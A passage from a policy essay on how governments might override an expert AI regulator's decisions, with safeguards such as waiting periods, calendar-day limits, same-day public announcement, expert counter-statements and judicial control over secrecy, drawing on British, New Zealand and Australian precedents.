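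The waiting period for loosening has the opposite purpose, which is to give critics time to change the legislature's mind. It would be a serious obstacle if a pandemic made a blocked model suddenly valuable. A legislature could allow a shorter wait in such an emergency, but it should still require a vote. Time limits should also run in calendar days. Britain's 28 days count only days on which Parliament sits, so a six-week recess could let an order last ten weeks or more without a vote.

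A government may want to keep its reasons for an override secret because they include details that would help someone build a weapon. Governments have long used similar arguments for secrecy. Chancellor Hugh Dalton defended the 1946 Act's lack of a publication duty by citing war and serious international tension. New Zealand's finance minister can delay publishing a direction on foreign currency if publicity would stop it from working, but must reconsider the delay at least once a year.

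In Lohmann's model, an override is useful only if the government faces some penalty for using it, and secrecy removes much of that penalty. For AI, the government should therefore announce every override on the day it is made, including its direction, its length and the name of the person responsible. As in Australia, the experts should be able to publish their own statement beside the government's. A small committee of legislators with security clearance could see the evidence that both sides had to leave out of their statements.

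Somebody other than the minister should decide how long those details stay secret, because under New Zealand's yearly review the person who gave the order makes that judgement. A judge could do it, with advice from scientists who did not work on the original decision. When an order loosens the rules, the regulator's estimate of the added risk should always be public. A figure such as "from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000" does not help an attacker, and voters need it to judge the risk their representatives have accepted for them.
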